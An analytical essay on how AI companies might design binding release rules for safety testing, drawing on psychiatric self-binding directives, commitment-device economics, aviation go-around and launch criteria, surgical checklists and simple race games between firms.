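Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) describes the safeguards. When a person writes a directive, she must have the capacity to make the treatment decision in question. She must state when the directive should take effect, what care she wants, how long compulsory treatment may last and when the directive expires. Before clinicians can treat her against her will,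 a second, independent psychiatrist must review the case and a judge must authorize the treatment. To revoke the directive, she must meet the same conditions as when she wrote it, so she can't cancel it merely by objecting during a crisis.

German law, by contrast, lets people refuse psychiatric treatment in advance, and clinicians must respect the refusal even if the person is in hospital involuntarily. But people can't order their own forced treatment under conditions they choose, as Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) explain in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. They can also revoke a directive without any formalities. Gloeckler and colleagues think this makes sense, because a person who revokes a refusal is only accepting care. By the same reasoning, a company could make its release rule easy to tighten and hard to loosen.

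Even with a judge involved, people disagree about whether the trigger has been met. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in a Dutch study also titled *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven people who had directives, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. One person's directive allowed for a bit of excitement, which is hard to distinguish from the start of mania. Another interviewee's sister phoned to warn that the interviewee was becoming ill, but the clinicians had seen her the day before and thought she was fine. Within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right.

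The process for enforcing a self-binding directive can also be too slow. A crisis may develop in days, but Scholten and colleagues report that legal authorization in the Netherlands can take more than four weeks. In one case that van Melle and colleagues describe, the court agreed that treatment was urgent, but the authorization still didn't arrive within the expected three days. In another, a patient had used her directive to request medication immediately on admission, but the hospital ward learned of the directive only a week later.

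An early trigger prevents more harm but makes it harder to be sure that the person has lost the capacity to decide for herself. Most patients who favour directives seem less troubled by this than ethicists and lawyers. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed answers from 565 people with the condition. Of these, 82 percent supported the idea, and 89 percent of the supporters said that illness distorted their thinking. Only six of those who were ambivalent or opposed worried that clinicians might act before the patient had lost capacity.

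The level of support is uncertain because only about 6 percent of recipients completed the survey, and the question began by telling them that some people think self-binding is a good idea. An earlier analysis of the same survey, *Why have I not been told about this?*, found more interest in self-binding among people who had experienced compulsory treatment and among those who trusted mental health services. Experience may have taught the first group what they are like in a crisis. AI managers have had few chances to learn this about themselves, since no company has had many dangerous launches.

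### Whether the calm self knows better

Twelve percent of the people in Gergel and colleagues' study rejected self-binding, and two-fifths of those who did said their thinking when ill was still valid. One person described mania as a happy and productive time and expected that no psychiatrist would agree. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and claimed the right to make bad decisions.

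Schelling worried about which of a person's conflicting selves a friend should side with. Elster replied that the authentic self is the one that can plan against the other. For example, a man who hides the bottle from his drunken self while sober doesn't make similar plans against his sober self when drunk. This test neatly tells the two selves apart, but the self that plans better may not have the better aims.

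*Giving as a Self-Control Problem* (Figueroa, Mol and colleagues, 2025) shows why with an experiment on charity. In it, 1,400 people in Britain chose a video to watch before deciding whether to keep £5, or keep £1 and have £8 go to Save the Children. A film about a girl in a war zone raised the share who gave by 18 percentage points, and people avoided it more than the other videos. The experiment sometimes overrode people's choices, and the film also made those who had wanted to avoid it more generous. Some people, while still calm, therefore seem to have protected themselves from their own compassion, and others apparently chose the film to make themselves give.

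Psychiatrists partly avoid choosing between a patient's earlier and later wishes by asking whether she still has the capacity to decide. A tense manager in launch week plainly has that capacity. She can understand the evidence, and she may know things about the model that she didn't know when she made the rule. Lost capacity, which can justify holding a patient to her earlier wishes, therefore doesn't justify holding the manager to her rule. The rule needs a different defence, such as the danger to outsiders or good evidence that people in her position err in a predictable direction.

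A release rule has one practical advantage over a directive. An unfinished test can trigger it, so nobody has to decide whether the manager is too excited to think clearly.

### Misprediction or disagreement

People who change their minds in a hot state may have failed to foresee what they would want, or may have foreseen it and disapproved. Most experiments on the hot-cold empathy gap can't distinguish these explanations, because participants don't know in advance that they will get a second choice. In a 2008 study by Sayette and colleagues, smokers named the payment they would require for delaying a cigarette in a later session, when they would be craving one. In that session, those who had named their price after smoking as usual raised it more than those who had named it while craving. The researchers concluded that the first group had underestimated the craving.

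Uhl (2011), in *Challenging the Intrapersonal Empathy Gap*, points out that some people may have meant their first answer as an instruction to their later selves, but nobody had offered them a way to enforce it. He compares this to watching Ulysses jump overboard from a ship without a mast. We couldn't tell whether Ulysses had underestimated the Sirens or had nothing to tie himself to.

Uhl therefore invited 170 students in Jena, Germany, to bind themselves by choosing when to collect their payment on a later morning. They would get €16.90 if they came between 6:00 and 6:15, and 80 cents less for each quarter of an hour after that. They chose twice, a week apart. Half were due to choose first at about 10:30 in the morning, when they were presumably rested, and then at about 5:30, when they were presumably sleepy. The other half had the reverse order.

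A random draw decided which of the two choices counted. In the first session, after learning when the second would be, each student decided whether the first or second choice would have an 80 percent chance of counting. Uhl calls favouring the first choice self-commitment. A student who expected to change her mind and disapproved of the change should have favoured her first choice. Students who favoured their second choice and then changed their minds in the predicted direction probably hadn't foreseen the change.

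Among those who chose first when rested, 31 left the decision mainly to their sleepy selves. Their average arrival time hardly changed between the two sessions, so Uhl found no sign that rested people had mispredicted. Among those who chose first when sleepy, 19 left the decision mainly to their rested selves, and they later picked times about eight minutes earlier on average, a barely statistically significant shift. Uhl concludes that sleepy people mispredict more than rested ones, and that rested people may knowingly disagree with their later preferences.

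The evidence for the second part of this conclusion is weak. The students who bound themselves when rested made almost the same choice when sleepy, so there was hardly any change to foresee. In every group, at least half the students picked the earliest slot or could have done so without moving the median, which left little room for more ambitious plans. Thirteen of the 78 students who completed the rested session dropped out before the end, and they may have been the ones who most disliked getting up.

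Uhl also thinks that being able to bind oneself gives the calm self an advantage. But 62 percent of those who chose first when sleepy bound their rested selves, compared with 52 percent of those who chose first when rested. This comparison isn't reliable because so many people dropped out of the group that started sleepy, but it doesn't support Elster's view that only the sober self makes such plans.

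The distinction matters for release rules because a manager can choose a restraint of the right strength if she knows how her preferences will differ in launch week, but not if she mispredicts them.

### Resolve without binding

A person who foresees temptation might simply decide to resist it. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou uses "resoluteness" to mean a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with one's present preferences. This conflict can make resoluteness look irrational.

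Andreou gives an example of why self-binding may be worthwhile. Someone wants a comfortable retirement, which requires her to save small amounts often. Each month she would rather spend the money and leave the saving to her later selves, because one contribution makes little difference. If she reasons this way every month, she will retire with no savings. A company that releases several models a year could likewise decide each time that one shortened test won't matter and that the next model will get the full test.

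Philosophers have defended resoluteness in two main ways. Some argue that it can be rational not to reopen a settled question. Others argue that we should judge a person's way of making decisions as well as each act. Someone who saves because she follows through on her plans does better than someone who reconsiders every month, so following through may be rational even in a month when she would rather spend. Andreou suggests that if such arguments succeed, paying for a penalty or removing an option may be needlessly roundabout, useful only to people who are irrationally irresolute.

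She also cautions that people who don't bind themselves may still be serious about their goals. A suitable commitment device may be hard to find, and a procrastinator can put off looking for one. A company without a release rule may therefore sincerely want one.

Resolve appeals to a company because it costs nothing and managers can abandon the plan if a good reason appears. But even if a rational person could be resolute, a particular manager may not be, and she may be a poor judge of whether she will.

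### The restraint bias

*The Restraint Bias* (Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt, 2009) found across four studies that people overestimate their ability to control hunger, drug craving and other impulses, and so expose themselves to too much temptation.

In one of these studies, smokers could earn more money by resisting a cigarette under more tempting conditions, such as holding it in their hand instead of leaving it on the desk. The researchers had told some of the smokers that they had good impulse control, and these smokers chose more tempting conditions and were more likely to smoke. Because the researchers supplied this belief, the experiment is better evidence than a survey would be that confidence leads people to expose themselves to temptation.

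Another study followed 55 people in a quit-smoking programme who had not smoked for at least three weeks. According to the British Psychological Society, those who thought they had more control said they were trying less hard to avoid temptations such as the company of other smokers. Four months later, people with an inflated view of their control were more likely to have relapsed. The study was small and did not assign people at random, so other differences between them could explain the result.

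Nordgren suggested in a Kellogg School of Management news release that the findings raise the question of how much oversight business and political leaders need. His studies concerned smoking and eating, so applying them to leaders is an extrapolation. If it holds, a manager who trusts her willpower might agree to an early launch date, invite customers to the announcement and leave the safety test until last. She would then face more pressure than someone who doubted herself, and have less protection against it.

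### Naive, partly naive and sophisticated people

Economists call people naive if they don't foresee their lapses, and sophisticated if they foresee them correctly. Partly naive people expect to lapse but underestimate how strong the temptation will be. To estimate the share of each type in their charity experiment, Figueroa and colleagues compared what people predicted they would give after each video with what similar people actually gave. Depending on the assumptions, 40 to 60 percent were sophisticated.

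Partial naivety can be worse than complete naivety. The manager described earlier underestimates how much delay will bother her in launch week. She expects the drawbacks of waiting for a safety test to outweigh the benefit by only 1, so she sets herself a penalty of 2 for releasing the model before the test is done, which looks like enough. In launch week the gap is really 6. She releases the model and accepts the penalty, because by her reckoning that week she is still 4 better off than if she had waited. She needed a penalty above 6 to make her wait.

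The table compares her with a sophisticated manager and a fully naive one. Any manager who predicts a gap sets a penalty 1 point above her prediction. α measures projection bias, from 0 (none) to 1 (the strongest).

| Manager | Predicted gap | Penalty | Launch week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated (α = 0) | 6 | 7 | Waits |
| Partly naive (α = 0.5) | 1 | 2 | Releases and pays 2 |
| Naive (α = 1) | None | None | Releases and pays nothing |

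The partly naive manager has more self-knowledge than the naive one but ends up worse off. The extra point in her penalty would have been enough only if her α had been below 0.1. Anyone with an α between 0.1 and 0.6 would see the need for a rule but write one that was too weak, then release anyway and incur the penalty.

She could avoid this by setting a penalty of 100, but a heavy penalty is costly when she may have good reasons to change plans. Suppose there is an even chance that an emergency will force the company to release early, and she must pay the penalty even then. In January she values the test at 8 and counts the delay as a loss of 4, so waiting is worth 4 more to her than releasing. A rule that makes her wait unless there is an emergency is therefore worth 2 on average. With a penalty of 7, she would pay 3.50 on average, so the sophisticated manager refuses it. The partly naive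 manager thinks a penalty of 2 will work. She expects to pay 1 on average, so she accepts it, but then she releases early and pays the penalty whether or not there is an emergency.

### Commitment savings accounts

Savings accounts can show whether people choose strong enough restraints. In a 2006 paper, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin studied a bank account in the Philippines that locked customers' money away until they reached a date or savings target they had chosen. Average savings rose by 81 percent. But half the customers made no deposit after opening the account, and of the 62 who had chosen a target amount, only six reached it within a year.

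These figures come from *When Commitment Fails* (John 2018), which tested a stricter account with a rural bank in the Philippines. The 913 people in the study lived in low-income areas, and all made a savings plan for an upcoming expense, such as school fees. John randomly offered half of them an account that required fixed deposits every week or two. Customers chose their own penalty, to be paid to charity if they missed their plan. She offered another quarter the older account, which restricted withdrawals but required no further deposits. The rest were the control group.

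By the date they had chosen for their goal, people offered the stricter account had saved an average of 429 pesos (about $10) more than the control group, compared with 148 pesos more for the older account. The average includes people who turned the offer down. Only 27 percent accepted it, and 55 percent of those failed to keep to their plan and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

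Most customers either stopped saving immediately after opening the account or completed the whole plan. Illnesses and lost jobs would have interrupted plans at various points, so bad luck probably explains only some of the failures. John thinks many of the customers who stopped had set penalties too low to overcome their reluctance to save. Some may also have signed up to please the person marketing the account at their door, which would fit the early failures. She considers this explanation along with overoptimism about income and conflict within the household.

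John also tried to measure sophistication by combining a test of whether people chose inconsistently over time between earlier and later rewards with their own reports of temptation. More sophisticated people were less likely to open the account, but those who did set higher penalties and failed less often. This matches the example of the managers, where the one who understands herself best refuses a weak rule and the partly naive one accepts it. In John's model, people who are close to fully naive are most at risk, because light penalties attract them and heavy ones deter people who are more self-aware.

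This part of her evidence is less certain than the failure rate. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do You Know Your Future Self?*, a summary of the study, says the team measured traits such as risk aversion and financial literacy but found nothing that predicted who would fail. That is hard to reconcile with John's result for sophistication, which depends on an indirect measure she devised for this setting.

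Such failures are common in other studies. John's review includes a 2010 study in which Giné and colleagues offered smokers in the Philippines an account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. The offer raised the share who quit smoking by 3 percentage points, but 66 percent of those who opened an account failed the test and lost an average of 277 pesos.

Signing up for a commitment is therefore poor evidence that a person understands her own weaknesses. Some people may even bind themselves more than they need to. In *Pessimism and Overcommitment*, Ek and Samahita (2019) gave people a tedious task with the option to surf the internet, and asked what they would pay to have the temptation removed. They found that people wanted more of this restraint than they needed. So not everyone chooses weak penalties, and a company that writes a strict rule may be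 overestimating the danger it is responding to.

### Setting the strength of a release rule

The managers who most need a strong release rule may write a weak one because they misjudge how launch week will affect them. Asking them to think harder about how they will feel may not help much. They could instead look at how often earlier launches, at their own company or elsewhere, went ahead with tests unfinished, and use that record to set the penalty for breaking the rule.

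Someone else could also set the penalty. *Choosing more aggressive commitment contracts for others than for the self* found that people pick stronger restraints for other people than for themselves. A board that won't be affected by the delay might therefore choose a penalty strong enough to work, but it might also choose one that is needlessly harsh.

In one study in John's review, by Kaur and colleagues in 2015, people followed through unusually well. They chose modest targets, but others had set large stakes. A company could similarly require only the two or three tests it considers essential and let its board set the consequences for managers who skip them.

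Removing an option avoids having to work out how large a penalty would deter people from taking it. In a 2016 study by Brune and colleagues, farmers could have their harvest proceeds deposited automatically into a restricted savings account, so they didn't have to decide later whether to save. Similarly, a company could give control of the final release step to someone outside the launch team, who would act only when the test results arrived. The managers would then need to foresee that they might be tempted, but they wouldn't need to predict how strongly.

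Breaking a commitment matters more for a company than for a saver. John's account raised average savings even though most customers failed, because the others saved enough to make up for them. If a company follows its rule for nine models and breaks it for a tenth that turns out to be dangerous, having followed it nine times doesn't make up for the harm.

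## Go/no-go criteria in aviation, spaceflight and surgery

Pilots, launch controllers and surgical teams mostly follow rules that were set before the pressure began, often by someone else, whereas savers and smokers choose their own restraints and often choose weak ones. A go/no-go criterion is a condition, fixed in advance, that must be met before an operation proceeds. A waiver is a formal decision to proceed when the condition isn't met. These fields have used such rules for years, so their records give some idea of whether following a rule leads to better decisions than relying on the judgment of the people on the spot, and whether those people obey the rule.

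| Rule | Who sets it | Who checks it | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff decision speed | The crew, from the manufacturer's data | The pilot who isn't flying, or an automatic voice | The captain, if the aircraft can't fly safely |
| Stabilized approach | The airline | Both pilots | Usually nobody officially, but in practice the crew |
| Launch commit criteria | NASA's engineers and managers | Launch controllers and computers | Managers, through a waiver |
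| Surgical safety checklist | The hospital, usually from an international model | Often a nurse, who reads it aloud | Nobody officially, but in practice the surgical team |

### Takeoff decision speed

An airliner accelerating for takeoff reaches a speed at which it can no longer stop before the end of the runway. Before each takeoff, the crew works out a decision speed, called V1, from the aircraft's weight, the wind, the temperature and the runway's length and condition. If an engine fails before V1, the captain stops, but if it fails later, the crew takes off on the remaining power and comes back to land.

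At 150 knots an aircraft covers about 250 feet a second, so two seconds of thought take 500 feet of runway. The crew can do the calculation much better at the gate. They don't yet know whether an engine will fail, but the rule covers both possibilities. Takeoff is about the best case for the premise that people choose better by setting a rule earlier, even though they know less then, because engineers have foreseen the emergency and tested how the aircraft performs in it.

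V1 also shows that a rule set in advance need not favour caution. After V1, stopping is usually more dangerous than taking off with a failed engine, even though it feels safer. In the early 1990s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the aviation industry produced a training guide on rejected takeoffs that had ended with an aircraft running off the runway. In more than half of them, the pilots had begun to stop after V1. This supports the rule but doesn't show how often pilots break it, because the cases were all accidents or incidents.

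### Unstable approaches and the 3 percent figure

Pilots have more time to apply the rule for landing, yet they seldom follow it. An approach is "stabilized" if the aircraft is on the correct path, needs only small corrections, and has its flaps and landing gear in position and suitable engine power. It must also descend no faster than 1,000 feet a minute and keep its speed between the reference landing speed and 20 knots above it. Widely used guidelines from the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, require the aircraft to meet these conditions by 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud, or 500 feet in clear weather. If it doesn't, most airlines require a go-around, in which the crew climbs away and either tries again or lands elsewhere.

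In their Flight Safety Foundation report *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, Blajev and Curtis (2017) state that about 3 percent of unstable approaches end in a go-around. They took this figure from earlier research, in which 3.5 to 4 percent of approaches were unstable and crews continued 95 to 97 percent of those. An article from the foundation attributes a similar figure, 2 to 3 percent, to studies by Airbus and the FAA. Some later sources only repeat the number. For example, a NASA paper by Zaal cites the foundation for it.

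Other figures in Blajev and Curtis's report allow a rough check. In data from almost 500,000 flights, crews went around on 0.29 percent of approaches, for any reason. If 4 percent of approaches were unstable and every go-around followed one of them, crews would have abandoned only about 7 percent of their unstable approaches. The true share would be lower, because some go-arounds have other causes, such as another aircraft on the runway. The 0.29 and 4 percent rates come from different sets of flights, but together they make it very unlikely that most crews obey the rule.

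The exact rate depends on what counts as unstable. Most airlines require a go-around if the aircraft misses one criterion, while one FAA data programme counts an approach as unstable only if it exceeds more than two limits. Airlines and other bodies that had tracked compliance told the project, off the record, that it was usually 3 to 5 percent, though a couple of airlines claimed nearly 100 percent.

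### Why pilots continue

The Presage Group, which did the psychological research for the project, surveyed 2,340 pilots. If a pilot had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach in the previous five years, the researchers randomly chose which event the pilot would describe. The table gives the pilots' average answers.

| | Went around | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the instability as risky or unmanageable (1 to 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
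| Influence of the instability on the decision (1 to 4) | 2.98 | 1.57 |
| Influence of peer or professional pressure to land (1 to 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Influence of commercial pressure to land (1 to 4) | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| Influence of company pressure to land (1 to 4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Influence of fatigue (1 to 4) | 1.64 | 1.77 |

Most pilots who continued the approach hadn't thought it was dangerous. Peer and commercial pressure played a slightly larger part in decisions to continue, but company pressure and fatigue didn't differ significantly between the groups. If these answers are accurate, pressure explains only a little of the disobedience. But a pilot who landed without trouble may remember the approach as safer than it seemed at the time. The study also randomized only which event each pilot recalled, not the conditions on the flight.

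Pilots who continued were also more likely to find their airline's criteria unrealistic. When asked for their own limits, pilots said an aircraft should be on the correct path by about 800 feet, but that they could correct its speed and rate of descent as late as about 500 feet. A pilot who thinks this way will see little reason to go around if the aircraft is slightly too fast at 1,000 feet.

Even so, pilots who had continued slightly agreed, on average, that they shouldn't have, while those who had gone around firmly disagreed that they had made the wrong choice. Fewer than half of the pilots who continued had discussed going around, and Blajev and Curtis say that in most of these crews nobody decided to continue. Landing remains the default in the cockpit, even though the rule requires a go-around when an approach is unstable.

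An official at the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, said that the vast majority of continued unstable approaches end safely and that this reinforces bad practice. The ATSB's *E190 continued unstable approach into Darwin* describes a crew that found the flaps in the wrong position during an unstable approach, corrected them and landed uneventfully. The airline's procedures had been unclear about when a crew could continue such an approach down to 500 feet.

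The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) wants airlines to treat the go-around as a normal, well-practised response. AIN's *Go Arounds Are Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) reports that the CAA found a worsening trend in safety data. It says the CAA called failing to go around when necessary "so insidious" because crews and organizations can mistake a good outcome for proof that the margin was acceptable. NASA had reasoned in much the same way about O-rings that were damaged but held.

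### The risk of landing and the risk of going around

How much disobeying the rule matters depends on how good the rule is. Blajev and Curtis cite a 16-year study in which 48 percent of landings that ran off the runway had followed an unstable approach. If about 4 percent of approaches are unstable, an aircraft was roughly 20 times as likely to run off the runway after an unstable approach as after a stable one. A difference this large is good reason to take the rule seriously, even though a go-around wouldn't remove all of the extra risk, since strong winds can cause both the instability and the accident.

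The number of accidents that obeying go-around rules would prevent is harder to estimate. Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent 54 percent of all accidents, which is 83 percent of the 65 percent that happen during approach and landing. But they describe the 83 percent as the share of runway excursions (aircraft leaving the runway) that a go-around could have avoided, and by their figures excursions make up only 33 percent of accidents. On that basis, going around could prevent about 27 percent of all accidents. They also cite an analysis in which going around would have prevented more than 80 percent of all approach and landing accidents, which would support the larger estimate. They admit that such studies are somewhat subjective.

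Even the role of unstable approaches in accidents is uncertain. AIN repeats the foundation's historical figure that they contribute to two-thirds of approach and landing accidents. Kaya's *Exploring unstable approaches in aviation utilising functional resonance analysis method* cites figures from the airlines' trade association for 2012 to 2016 that put their involvement at only 16 percent. The gap is too wide to be chance alone, so the two counts probably use different definitions or cover different kinds of accident.

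Going around can also be dangerous. The crew must add power, climb, retract the flaps and landing gear, and avoid other aircraft at short notice. A short-haul pilot goes around perhaps once or twice a year, and a long-haul pilot once every two or three years. About one in ten go-around reports describes a potentially hazardous result, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits or running short of fuel.

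Go-arounds, or abandoned landings, seem to be more dangerous when the crew decides late. Blajev and Curtis reviewed 64 go-arounds described in accident and incident reports. Crews had delayed the decision in 39 percent of the high-risk cases, compared with 8 percent of the moderate-risk ones. These cases weren't a random sample, but they suggest that a crew that follows the rule after a short delay may lose much of its benefit.

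Comparing the two choices properly would require accident rates for crews that continued and crews that went around after similar approaches. Without those rates, the evidence supports a go-around after a seriously unstable approach much better than it supports one after every minor breach. Blajev and Curtis accept this and want airlines to drop criteria that require go-arounds from very low-risk approaches, because a needless go-around replaces a small risk with a larger one.

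They also suggest planning exceptions in advance. They expect pilots to obey a more reasonable policy more often, but in 2017 they were still recommending a trial. Suppose an airline requires a go-around if the aircraft hasn't touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. The crew might be allowed to extend this to ten seconds on a long, dry runway, provided that they all agree before descending and the runway exceeds the required length by a set margin. They could not extend it on a short, slippery runway. Pilots could then take the day's conditions into account, but would have to do so before the last few seconds.

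### Late flights and thunderstorms

The pilots' survey relied on memory. Rhoda and Pawlak (1999), in *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft*, instead used radar to track flights arriving in the Dallas–Fort Worth area on nine thunderstorm days in 1997. In nearly 2,000 encounters with bad weather, pilots flew through it about two-thirds of the time and around it the rest.

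Air traffic controllers had a rule of thumb that pilots avoid rain of level 3 or above on a six-level scale. More than 25 kilometres from the airport, the rule predicted pilots' behaviour fairly well. Within 20 to 30 kilometres it failed, because nearly all pilots flew through whatever they met, including some storms of level 5. They may have been reluctant to give up so close to landing, and they may have had less room to turn. The researchers didn't have the radio conversations that might have explained the pilots' choices.

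Pilots flew into storms more often when they were running more than 15 minutes late. Among flights that met heavy weather more than 25 kilometres from the airport, 14 of 36 late flights (39 percent) flew through it, compared with 31 of 175 others (18 percent). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It is consistent with schedule pressure making pilots take more risk, but it does not show that pressure was the cause. Storms may have both delayed these flights and blocked their alternative routes, and crews that had already spent extra time in the air may have had less fuel for another detour.

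Pilots were also more likely to fly through heavy weather if another aircraft had used the same route in the previous ten minutes. About 56 percent did so, compared with 26 percent of other pilots. Following can be sensible, since the first aircraft's safe passage is evidence about the storm. But Rhoda and Pawlak warn that dangerous winds can develop in the few minutes between two aircraft.

### Launch commit criteria

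NASA's conditions for a launch, called launch commit criteria, include limits on pressures, temperatures, weather and much else. For example, lightning within 10 nautical miles of the flight path generally requires a 30-minute wait. NASA's *Artemis II Weather Criteria* sets out separate conditions for moving that mission's rocket to the pad and for launching it.

Launch controllers watch the readings during the countdown and report any that are outside their limits. The launch director can then hold the clock while engineers investigate. The countdown for Artemis II, the first crewed flight to the Moon since 1972, began about two days before liftoff, according to NASA (2026). It included planned holds, which Newsday describes as a buffer in the schedule, so engineers could investigate a problem without automatically missing the launch. If they can't resolve a problem in time, NASA tries again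 another day.

In the last minutes before a launch, computers check many of the conditions and can stop the countdown themselves. On five occasions between 1984 and 1994, computers shut down a space shuttle's main engines after ignition but before liftoff. No manager had to overcome the wish to launch in those seconds, though managers could have changed the limits the computers enforced or approved a waiver earlier.

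To get a waiver, engineers must explain in writing why it is safe to proceed, and the managers responsible for the requirement must approve the waiver. This leaves a record of who made the decision, but managers can grant a waiver flight after flight, as they did with the O-rings, until the criterion has little effect.

NASA found some of Artemis II's problems long before launch day. *Artemis 2 SLS wet dress rehearsal latest news* (2026) reports that a fueling test on February 2 and 3, 2026 revealed hydrogen leaks, and NASA ran a second test on February 19. On the eve of the launch, *Countdown is on for NASA's Artemis II crewed mission around the moon* (Byrne, 2026) reported that managers considered the leaks and a faulty helium system fixed, and that the launch director intended to launch only when the rocket was ready.

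On launch day, NASA had to make a quick judgment about an unexpected battery reading. It concluded that the sensor was probably faulty, not the battery, and cleared the mission. According to Live Science (2026), the rocket lifted off on April 1 after only minor battery and range problems. Even an exact limit can leave room for argument, because a reading outside it may come from a dangerous fault or a bad instrument. People who want to launch have a motive to blame the instrument, though they are sometimes right to do so.

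Launch teams do postpone launches when a criterion isn't met, often by a day or more. But calculating a compliance rate would require counting both these postponements and the launches that went ahead after managers waived a criterion or explained away a reading.

### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization published its surgical safety checklist in 2008. The surgical team goes through its 19 items during three pauses, before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, checks for allergies, and counts instruments and sponges. Many items prompt a conversation but, unlike launch criteria, don't specify which answer should stop the operation.

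Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals around the world and reported the results in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009). They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent and major complications from 11 to 7 percent. The share of patients who received all six safety measures the researchers tracked rose from 34 to 57 percent.

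These are large improvements, but the study had no comparison hospitals. Staff also knew researchers were studying them, which may have made them more careful in other ways. Because many patients still did not receive all six measures, it is hard to say which part of the programme saved lives.

Urbach and colleagues studied a much larger rollout of checklists in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). They compared the outcomes of more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. The data are compatible with a reduction of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, but not with the halving that Haynes and colleagues saw.

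Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but a record may show only that someone ticked a box. Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at a children's hospital in Texas whose records showed full compliance with the checks before incision. On average, teams carried out about 4 of the 13 checks. If Ontario's teams behaved similarly, the province's results reflect the effect of requiring the checklist more than the effect of using it. Ontario's patients also had a lower death rate to begin with, so there was less room for improvement.

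Surgical teams face pressure to proceed as well. In *Production Pressure in the Work Environment* (1994), Gaba, Howard and Jump surveyed anaesthetists in California. Nearly half had seen pressure on an anaesthetist compromise a patient's safety. Thirty percent reported strong or intense pressure from surgeons to go ahead with an operation the anaesthetist wanted to cancel. Those with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply, and the survey didn't measure harm to patients. But it shows that someone can have the authority to stop and still find it hard to use.

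### What goes with obedience

None of these studies changed only one feature of a rule. Claims about which features make people obey are therefore inferences from comparing very different kinds of work, though some direct evidence supports a few of them.

Measuring against an exact trigger mainly helps if someone other than the decision-maker looks at the result. Pilots can read their speed and height to within a few knots and feet, yet they continue most unstable approaches. Many airlines' flight-data systems report an approach only if it misses more than one criterion, although company policy requires a go-around if it misses even one. In the go-around project, 54 of the 128 airline managers estimated their own company's compliance, and their average guess was 34 percent, about ten times the industry figure. A few may have worked for unusually careful airlines, but most probably didn't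 know how rarely their pilots followed the rule.

Some evidence suggests that people are more willing to stop when stopping is cheap. Airlines that were more likely to divert to another airport after a go-around had a go-around rate of 0.20 percent, compared with 0.35 percent at the others. A diversion costs much more than a second landing attempt, so crews may hesitate to go around when they expect to divert, although the airlines may have differed in other ways. Cost can't be the only factor, because launch teams regularly postpone space launches even though that costs far more than an ordinary go-around.

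Not blaming crews for going around is probably useful, but it didn't ensure that pilots obeyed the rule here. Only 3 to 7 percent of pilots said their company reprimanded crews for going around. Half or fewer said it reprimanded crews for landing from an unstable approach, and this share was about the same among pilots who had obeyed the rule and those who hadn't.

It may help if anyone in the team can call a halt. Among pilots who went around, 56 percent recalled someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13 percent of those who continued the approach. The prompt may have changed the decision, or an obviously bad approach may have led to both the prompt and the go-around. Blajev and Curtis recommend that the pilot who isn't responsible for the decision announce on every approach whether it is stable. A junior pilot then doesn't have to decide whether to challenge the captain,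 and a missing announcement is a sign that something is wrong.

They think automatic alerts could be the most effective remedy. One Honeywell system begins at 450 feet and announces by 300 feet if the approach is unstable. This leaves pilots less room for interpretation, but they can still land. The space shuttle's computers went further and shut the engines down. An airline could test the alerts by switching them on in half its aircraft, chosen at random, and comparing how often crews in each half went around.

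The airlines that claimed nearly 100 percent compliance would also be worth studying, since their pilots face much the same weather and schedules as other pilots. If their figures are right, pilots can do much better than the usual 3 percent. But the airlines' accounts were off the record and don't explain how they did it.

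## Poor judgment or rational response to a race

An AI company that waits for a safety test may permanently lose customers to a competitor, a risk that a pilot doesn't face when she aborts a landing. The company's managers can therefore have a sound reason to release early, even when they are calm. This race incentive, a real gain from moving before rivals, calls for a different remedy than poor judgment does.

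### Three games

Suppose two companies have each finished a model and must each choose between releasing it now and holding it until a safety test is complete. The table gives one company's payoff, in units of long-run profit, for each combination of choices. Its rival faces the same payoffs.

| | Both hold | Only it releases | Only it holds | Both release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
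| Temptation game | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Coordination game | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by releasing, whatever its rival does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if the rival holds, and 3 instead of 1 if the rival releases. Both companies therefore release and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both held. A company that promises on its own to hold loses 2 when its rival releases, and better judgment wouldn't change that. The companies need a rule that binds both of them, with a penalty of more than 2 for breaking it.

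In the temptation game, holding always earns a company 1 more than releasing. Suppose launch pressure adds 2 to the value that managers feel in releasing, but nothing to the company's profit. Releasing then feels worth 7, against 6 for holding, if the rival holds, and 5 against 4 if the rival releases, so the managers release. A company that had bound itself beforehand to hold would earn 1 more whatever its rival did. This is the situation in which the argument about worse judgment supports a rule that one company adopts alone.

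In the coordination game, holding is the better choice only if the rival holds too. A calm company should hold if it thinks the chance that the rival will hold is above two in three. A conditional rule, under which each company holds as long as the other verifiably does, fits this game well because neither gains by breaking it. An unconditional promise might also work, since a rival that believed the promise would do best to hold. But if the rival released anyway, the company that made the promise would be left with a payoff of 1.

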